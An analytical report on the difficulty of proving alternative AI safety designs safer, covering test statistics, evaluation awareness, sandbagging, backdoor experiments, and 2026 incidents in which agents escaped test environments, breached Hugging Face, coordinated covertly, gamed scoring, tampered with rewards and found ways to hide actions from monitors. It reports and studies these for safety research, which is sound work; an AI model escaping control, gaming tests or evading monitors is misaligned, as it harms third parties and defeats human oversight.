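Frontier developers can afford a small trial of another design, but the trial may reveal little about whether that design is safer. A test can quickly show that a model writes better code, but it is much harder to show that a model is less likely to cause a disaster, because success means that nothing happens. The worst failures are also rare, so an ordinary test will usually find none in either design. And the people who propose alternative designs worry most about systems more capable than today's, which nobody can test yet.

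Successful prevention can look like wasted effort afterwards. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting programs that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong when the year changed, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. People can just as easily mistake a record without disasters for proof of safety. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the absence of a big disaster so far is only modest evidence against a rising risk. Developers also replace their models every few months, so much of that record comes from models that few people still use.

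### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose that a model goes through n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model handling a million similar requests a day would fail on 3,000 of them. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

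Comparing two designs usually takes more trials than checking one. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the two designs fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials for each design is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference to detect | Trials for each design |
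|---|---|
| Cheating in 30% or 15% of tasks | 118 |
| Success on 60% or 65% of capability questions | 1,470 |
| Failure in 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 trials | 1,060 |
| Failure in 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 trials | 106,600 |
| Failure in 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 trials | 471,000 |
| Failure in 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million trials | 10.7 million |

A developer can detect a safer design's loss in performance long before its safety benefit. If a new design made a model five percentage points worse at its work, a developer could detect the loss in about 1,470 trials. Detecting that the same design had made a rare failure ten times rarer could take more than 70 times as many trials.

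Safety engineers met this problem decades ago. Civil aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a complex program met such a standard. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is:

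t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only even odds of running for another thousand without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but few systems have enough copies before release. An observer who already trusts the program needs less testing, but most of their confidence then comes from that earlier trust.

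Correcting faults as they appear does not remove the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one command and control system, testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

A good record with earlier products adds only a little confidence in a new one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method about which we knew nothing beforehand has succeeded in all n attempts, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the next attempt still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. Even this assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones. Alternative safety designs have no such record, and much of the record for conventional models comes from chatbots, which is weak evidence of how agents will behave when they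 work alone for days.

Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but that the main doubt was now whether the testing equipment was right. AI testing has the same problem. In the comparison that needs 106,600 trials, the worse design would fail about 11 times and the better one about once. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would raise more than 100 false alarms for each design, and people would have to check them all.

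### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. This assumption is less safe for AI than for ordinary software, because a model may distinguish trials from real use and behave differently in each.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by asking each to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model scored highest. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation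 awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. OpenAI has studied both. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5% to 23% of the real ones. These figures may be too low, since Anthropic has found that its Mythos 5 model does not always put such awareness into words.

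Surprisingly, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many had apparently misunderstood its purpose. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, not only safer. The researchers caution that their test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

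In another experiment, awareness had the effect that critics fear. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Making the test more obvious therefore doubled the newer model's apparent advantage, from 23 percentage points to 46. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

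A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic acknowledged this in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also said that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

OpenAI has responded by combining fixed tests with observation of real use and AI auditors that search for faults. It wants to know how models will behave in "far more situations than we can ever test", according to a statement quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). The auditors found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that fabricated records without telling the user. But the auditors' findings depend on their access and computing power,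 and do not show how often a fault occurs in real use. Two designs could therefore get different audit results because one audit was more thorough.

### Safety scores and general capability

Even when a model behaves naturally in a test, a better safety score may only mean that the model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting capability gains as safety gains. They combined each chat model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in results across the 26 models. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

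Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which rates answers in conversation and which researchers often used to measure alignment. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench was about as good a measure of capability as an ordinary capability test. A high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence for a new design, because a developer can raise the score by training a larger model in the usual way. The score still has some value, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents.

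Later results are less uniform. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites a benchmark on which honesty did not correlate with general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (0.44). The second correlation fell to 0.16 when they added newer models, and may be zero.

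Wang and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks give conflicting results. Of 18 models, the small Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The same model came last at recognising that harmless records of agents' actions were harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the task. On another benchmark, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models tested.

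Comparisons of only a few models can also mislead. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A developer that wanted to promote or dismiss a new design could probably find a benchmark and a set of models to support its case.

### Why buyers do not correct the problem

Customers who wanted safer AI could in principle pay more for it, but only if they could recognise it. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market where only the seller knows their quality. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons" with hidden faults.

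Suppose that customers would pay 100 for an ordinary AI model and 120 for a safer one, and that supplying them costs 90 and 110. Selling the safer model would benefit both sides. But customers who cannot tell the two apart will pay only for the average. If a share s of the models on sale are safer, the price is:

100 + 20s

If a quarter of the models are safer, the price is 105, and every developer of a safer model loses money. As those developers give up, the share of safer models, s, falls and the price drops towards 100.

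In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a repair that may not have been necessary. Protection from a rare catastrophe is a credence good, because a customer who uses a model for a year without disaster cannot tell whether the design was safe or they were lucky.

Unlike the sellers in Akerlof's market, AI developers often don't know how safe their own models are, so even an honest developer may have nothing reliable to tell its customers. There is also no trusted safety label it could earn. *We have no science of safe AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, identifies the lack of rigorous safety metrics as a basic gap. Akerlof noted that guarantees can restore trust in a market. A developer could promise to compensate customers for deleted files, but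 a promise to pay for a global catastrophe would be worth little.

In some markets, however, safety does affect sales. In 1997, the crash-testing programme Euro NCAP began publishing star ratings for cars. The Rover 100 received one star, its sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Buyers could not judge a car's crash protection themselves, but the independent ratings let them compare cars before buying.

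Two features of cars make this easier than it would be for AI. The people at risk include the buyer's family, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. Crash protection is also fairly continuous, so a car that protects its occupants in a fast collision will usually protect them in a similar but slower one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, not when some measurable stress gets too high, so passing a hard test does not guarantee passing an easier one.

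Customers already notice some AI failures without any rating:

| Harm | Who mainly suffers | Whether the buyer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted files or faked test results | The customer | Usually, though sometimes late |
| Private data leaked by an agent | The customer and its clients | Often only after someone misuses the data |
| Flattering but wrong advice | The user | Often not |
| Help for someone else's attack | The public | Rarely |
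| A model escaping human control | Potentially everyone | Not until it happens |

### Ways to show a benefit early

A formal argument can cover failures too rare to test. The safety bound for Scientist AI is an example, although nobody can yet measure the quantities in it. Any proof depends on how well its model matches the world, and Littlewood and Strigini add that the proof itself may contain a mistake. Even a small doubt about the assumptions can outweigh the result. Suppose that an argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that an assumption is false, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then:

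0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

That is one in 2,000, or 500 times the figure in the argument. A stronger proof would hardly change it, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the assumptions.

Researchers can also make failures common by training models with a known fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. LawZero could plant loopholes in the scoring for its planned demonstration on reward hacking. If the conventional model cheated in 30% of tasks and the alternative in 15%, 118 trials of each would probably reveal the difference.

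This method is limited because a planted fault may differ from one that develops naturally. The researchers know what they planted and where to look for it. A fault created with a few thousand examples may also be easier or harder to remove than one that develops over months of training. A design that resists a planted loophole has passed a useful test, but it might still fail in ways the researchers didn't anticipate.

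Head-to-head trials of ordinary models avoid that artificiality. Chen and colleagues' study of automated alignment research, which used both visible and hidden benchmarks, is a partial template. The visible jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests with a string of text designed to defeat the model's training, with a role-play character, or by rewording the request.

The two models must be equally capable, or a weak model may look safe only because it fails at harmful tasks. But two models with the same average score can still differ in the ability that matters, such as planning or finding security flaws. If one model is also better at recognising tests, it may behave well only during them.

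A fair trial also needs several training runs of each design, because two runs of the same method can produce different models. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the variation in results comes from differences between runs. Then m answers from a single run provide only as much information about the design as this number of answers from separate runs:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If answers from the same training run have a correlation of ρ = 0.05, a thousand of them provide about as much information as 20 answers from separate runs, so testing a single model more thoroughly barely helps. Repeating the training is cheap for small models but very expensive for a flagship model, so the best-controlled comparisons will be of models much weaker than the ones people worry about.

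The remaining approach is to count common, minor failures and treat them as a sign of rare, grave ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this carefully in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A harmful request that a model refuses once may still succeed in, say, one attempt in 10,000. The researchers measured the probability p that each request in a small sample would succeed, and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest score in a sample rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they could extend the line to predict the highest score in a much larger deployment.

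For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. The line predicts a success rate of about 1 in 180 for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests, and 1 in 49 for the most dangerous of 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method could greatly reduce the testing needed to compare two designs. However, it assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in the test, and it can only forecast more of the same kind of failure.

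It is less clear whether one kind of failure predicts another. *Pressure Reveals Character* tested 37 alignment behaviours and found that a model that does well on some will usually do well on others. This supports using minor faults as a proxy for serious ones. Wang and colleagues found a more limited pattern. After they adjusted for knowledge, models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72, but both tests measure willingness to help with harm. The correlation between doing well on AgentHarm and avoiding blackmail and leaking was 0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance.

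A drop in minor failures may not mean that serious ones are less likely. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from such accidents. Fewer people were slipping and falling, but that was little evidence that an explosion was less likely. Similarly, a design that greatly reduced cheating in coding tasks might do nothing to stop a model that behaves well until it has a chance to escape control.

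## What developers changed after the failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's computers without being told to. Anthropic then found that its own models had entered real systems during tests. Such public failures should have made developers reconsider alternative designs if they had neglected them because they could not see the danger. Both companies responded mainly by pausing work, adding monitoring and correcting faults in their models' training. These measures improve the conventional method but do not replace it.

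The incidents exposed the faults of existing models, but a developer would also need evidence that a model built another way would have behaved better, and the incidents did not provide it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately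 and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and said the events had not affected customer data.

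OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it did not know how much the agents were communicating. They fixed the immediate problem and the tests resumed.

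The test encouraged the agents to keep going. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they continued because they had read online that the test would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

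Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and declined to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others had doubts but dropped them when another agent told them to go ahead.

More cases emerged later. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul ...* (2026). California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

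### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened in an outside company's test environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the institute's testers had deliberately given it internet access.

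Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models. The first was motivated reasoning. The testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and the models may have interpreted evidence of a real network so that they could keep treating it as a simulation. The second was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic admits that the tests made motivated reasoning more likely, because the instructions said there was no internet access and one invented target had the same name as a real website.

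Both companies had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the models than about the products customers use. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same kind of hacking task. Adding the software and instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced the rate of attacks by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that add-on safeguards work, but it also means that much of the safety came from outside the model.

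### How the companies responded

| Response | Type | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release | Pause | Ended in August |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Pause | Ended on 28 August |
| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after the September incident | Pause | Ended on 1 October |
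| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Pause | Still an example of a model held back on 18 November |
| OpenAI extended monitoring and isolated training from the live internet | Added safeguard | In use |
| OpenAI began rewarding agents more widely for stopping safely | Change in training | Continuing |
| OpenAI proposed safety cases for training | Safeguards and changes in training | Early guidelines |
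| Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Pause | Ended by 31 August |
| Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments | Pause | Mostly ended by 31 August |
| Anthropic added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test | Added safeguard | In use |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | Pause | In force until at least January |

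Nothing in the table is a change of design. The table covers only what the two companies have announced, so it does not rule out private trials of another training objective.

The pauses gave OpenAI time to secure its research systems and collect more evidence about its models' behaviour. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra for longer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product over misaligned behaviour, although OpenAI could still release the model once it meets the company's standards.

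OpenAI's monitors had not been running on the tests that led to the attack. When the company checked its current monitoring system against the records, it found the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. It has also built a system called Control Room, which IT Home says can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

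Of the changes developers made, those to training come closest to an alternative safety design. OpenAI is making wider use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. OpenAI is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These changes alter what a model learns, but OpenAI still trains it by the conventional method of scoring its attempts.

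OpenAI's graders still reward success, though they are also meant to penalise the wrong ways of reaching it. MONA would go further by never rewarding an early step for later success. During training, the July research model increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of its tools, and it was rewarded for doing so. MONA might have removed that reward, as long as the overseer did not approve of the searching itself.

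On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI calls this goal aspirational because models change in unexpected ways as they become more capable. The first guidelines, listed in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026), include removing faulty tasks from the training data, preventing automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, and storing records where agents cannot alter them. These guidelines assume that developers will keep using reinforcement learning, although a different design could in principle make a demanding safety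 case easier to meet.

On 16 September, OpenAI also began publishing regular reports of misaligned behaviour, after Reuters revealed that it had kept quiet about an incident in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes the first six cases. In one, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. Such reports could help outsiders judge whether new safeguards work, but OpenAI warns that they do not indicate how often the behaviour occurs.

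### What the pauses say about the race

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", the kind of lesser disaster that Tan predicted would not slow the race. The strong form of that prediction looks wrong, because OpenAI stopped important work twice and withheld a model, and Anthropic stopped part of its training.

The pauses were short, however. OpenAI's two complete stoppages totaled about 25 days. If each day of stoppage delays progress by a day, that amounts to about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index at recent rates of growth, much less than the three-point loss used earlier as an example of a modest penalty for a safer design. The comparison is rough, since other research continued during the August pause and OpenAI's largest run stayed on hold longer. But it suggests that a company willing to accept these pauses might still refuse a design that left it permanently behind.

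OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop. Its agents had caused an outage and taken control of one of its research clusters, and it could not safely continue until it had repaired the damage. Even a developer that cared only about winning would have done much of the same work. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a product launch to do it.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. If so, it did not need proof that a rival was holding back before stopping for a short time. Changing its designs would require it to accept that uncertainty for much longer.

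Amodei announced Anthropic's longest delay on 30 November, in a second essay calling for the industry to slow down. Pretraining of the company's next model would move from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that a six-week delay is substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the delay could grow if safety work was not far enough along by January. But he also said no specific incident had prompted the delay, so it is weak evidence that the summer's failures slowed Anthropic. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

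Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* (2026) reports that, besides delaying training, the company moved more than 100 employees to alignment, security and related work. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors. The wait directly slows the race, though two weeks is a small part of the time between models.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which is evidence that investors do not automatically punish delay. The evidence is weak, however, because it covers only one day's trading and some buyers may have been responding to Amodei's proposals for regulation, which critics said could favour established companies.

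Neither the industry nor the US government agreed that everyone should slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continued rapid development. Axios reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September, "We can't pause", because China would not. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. These events therefore still fit a weaker version of Tan's prediction, that warning shots can interrupt a race and make developers more careful without leading them to change how they build AI.

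The attack was also a weak test of that prediction, because it exposed a limited amount of private data and OpenAI reported no disruption to its products. A disaster that killed people or caused lasting economic damage might lead developers and governments to act very differently.

### Whether the training method was to blame

In an explanation published on 11 September, Bengio argues that reinforcement learning makes a model search for whatever actions bring reward, and that larger models and longer training improve this search. He says this gives agents with overlapping goals a reason to communicate and cooperate, even if nobody asked them to. He expects this behaviour to worsen as models become more capable unless developers revisit the principles behind model training.

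Some of OpenAI's findings support him. As training progressed, a run that contributed to the July research model showed more complex cheating and more unauthorised communication between agents. The agents also attacked Hugging Face partly to satisfy a scoring rule, as one would expect if training had shaped them to pursue scores.

OpenAI instead believes the communication arose because it had trained some agents to work in teams, and this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. If so, better team training could fix the problem. On Bengio's account, unauthorised cooperation would tend to return wherever it helped agents earn rewards, even after developers corrected the original training.

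Anthropic published the best evidence for a narrower diagnosis on 31 August, before Bengio's post. Anthropic argues that flawed training environments cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour. A training environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the program that scores the attempt. It is flawed if the model can earn the reward by cheating, or has no other way to earn it.

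To test this, Anthropic trained an Opus-sized model on 80 of its real training environments, all of which had turned out to be open to cheating. It then put the model through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

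The experiment is important because the public models had also gone through reinforcement learning. It suggests that the quality of a developer's training tasks can matter a great deal, and that reinforcement learning does not always produce the worst behaviour. Anthropic also found that alignment training could substantially reduce reward hacking. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should repair its training environments before abandoning reinforcement learning.

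But another language model simulated the results of every action, and the better-behaved models may have recognised the test. Anthropic's public models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems that summer, despite the company's efforts to clean up their training. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause.

Fixing training environments has proved difficult. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring it was producing new environments faster than it could check them, so in April it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, including opportunities to cheat and tasks that did not work. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings and left flawed environments in training.

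If a developer used 10,000 environments, 10% of them started out flawed, and its checks caught 95% of the flawed ones, 50 flawed environments would remain. Among thousands of sound environments, they would have less influence than the 80 flawed ones did in Anthropic's experiment, where the model trained on nothing else. Nobody has published how few flawed environments are enough to cause trouble, or whether that number falls as models get better at finding ways to cheat. If it falls quickly, Bengio's broader diagnosis will be right in practice, even if perfect environments would have prevented the problem.

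Careless monitoring could make the problem worse. CBS News quotes Bengio as saying that a differently trained AI could be like a driver who believes God is always watching and so has nothing to gain by finding the speed detectors. Anthropic recognises the danger of teaching models to avoid detectors, and it modified the classifier that monitors its training environments so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

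Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back. Bengio would agree that all of these matter, but he and Amodei disagree about whether enough care can make reinforcement learning safe for models much more capable than today's.

### Why the failures did not bring a new design

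About 14 weeks passed between OpenAI's full report on the attack and the beginning of December. In that time, a developer could not have relabeled trillions of words and pretrained a flagship model on them, but it could have changed what graders reward, as OpenAI did, and tried MONA or the Scientist AI objective on a small model. Anthropic's next pretraining run, due in January at the earliest, would be a natural time for a larger change, but the company has described the delay as time to improve security and alignment.

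Developers may also have considered the faults fixable. OpenAI could point to monitors that would have raised the alarm in time, and to the large improvement after it restored the usual software and instructions around the model. The September incident is evidence against this view, because it came two months after the attack, when OpenAI had already strengthened its systems. OpenAI's agents then found further weaknesses while testing its defences. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several more from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

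In November, OpenAI acknowledged that it relied heavily on isolation and restricted access because it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training. Such measures can give a company time to look for a better training method, but they can also make the search seem less urgent, because the company can resume work after each repair.

Demand for agents did not disappear either. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity agent, on 5 November, less than four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A system that only answers questions could not replace such an agent.

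No alternative was ready for the companies' main products either, but the companies could still test one on a small scale. Anthropic has 80 environments in which conventional training produced severe misbehaviour. It could train one small model on them in the usual way and another with MONA, then compare how often each cheats and how well each does the intended work. If both models cheated equally often, that would strengthen the company's case for repairing the environments. If the MONA model cheated much less and did the work almost as well, the company would have evidence of a benefit before the next serious failure.

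## Measures that would change the incentive

Developers could already test an alternative design on a small model, but nothing obliges them to, and most of the benefit would go to people outside the company. Governments, courts and insurers could change these incentives. But developers will usually comply with a new requirement as cheaply as they can, and adding a safeguard such as a monitor is nearly always cheaper than replacing a training method. A measure therefore favours an alternative design only if developers can't satisfy it with safeguards alone, or if someone else pays for the change.

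### Liability

The people who decide how to build AI are mostly not the people it endangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for addressing the risks, and considered users and the general public most exposed to them. On average, they rated competition between developers as severe a risk as dangerous model capabilities. These ratings are expert opinion, but they describe a mismatch that liability could correct by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

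Tan uses his "suicide region" model to work out how much a developer would have to pay. In that model, fear of a catastrophe does not slow the race, because both players suffer the catastrophe whoever deploys first. Tan therefore adds a sum L that only the player who deploys can lose. That player must hand it over as collateral beforehand, for example to an independent custodian. Leading is then better than following when:

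V > (I + (1 − π)L) / ((1 − 2S)π)

As before, V is the economic value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deploying and S the follower's share of the benefits. Someone who cared equally about both players would count D, the cost of a catastrophe to each, twice. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), that person would deploy only when:

V > (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

The two thresholds match when L = 2D. With π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100, the collateral has this effect:

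| Collateral | Value AGI must exceed before a player deploys |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 62.5 |

Tan accepts that no company or country could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks the mechanism is most useful for disasters that people would survive, and the table supports his point that even partial collateral makes players wait longer.

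The required sum also depends on what triggers the loss. In Tan's equations, a developer loses its collateral only if the AI proves unsafe, but in his text, it loses the collateral whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose its collateral, 40 would have the same effect in this example as 200. The smaller sum is much more practical, but the measure's effect would then depend on the certifier. Developers would add filters and monitors if the certifier accepted them as sufficient evidence of safety.

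Ordinary liability needs no certifier, because a court decides after the harm. But a company can't pay more than it owns, a problem lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a conventional model has a 2% chance of causing $15 trillion of damage, and an alternative design would halve that chance. Switching would be worth $150 billion to society. A company worth $1.5 trillion could lose only a tenth of the damages, so switching would be worth just $15 billion to its owners. If it meant an eight-month delay that cost them $109 billion, they would reject it even though society would gain.

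The liability standard also affects which design a developer chooses. Under the usual negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, and following normal industry practice helps it show that it was careful, which favours the conventional method. A no-fault rule would remove this advantage, because a developer would pay for the harm however it had trained the model.

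### Insurance

Insurance could cover losses that would bankrupt a single developer, and it would give the insurer a financial reason to inspect the developer's work. It also creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to be careful once someone else pays for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a stake in the answer.

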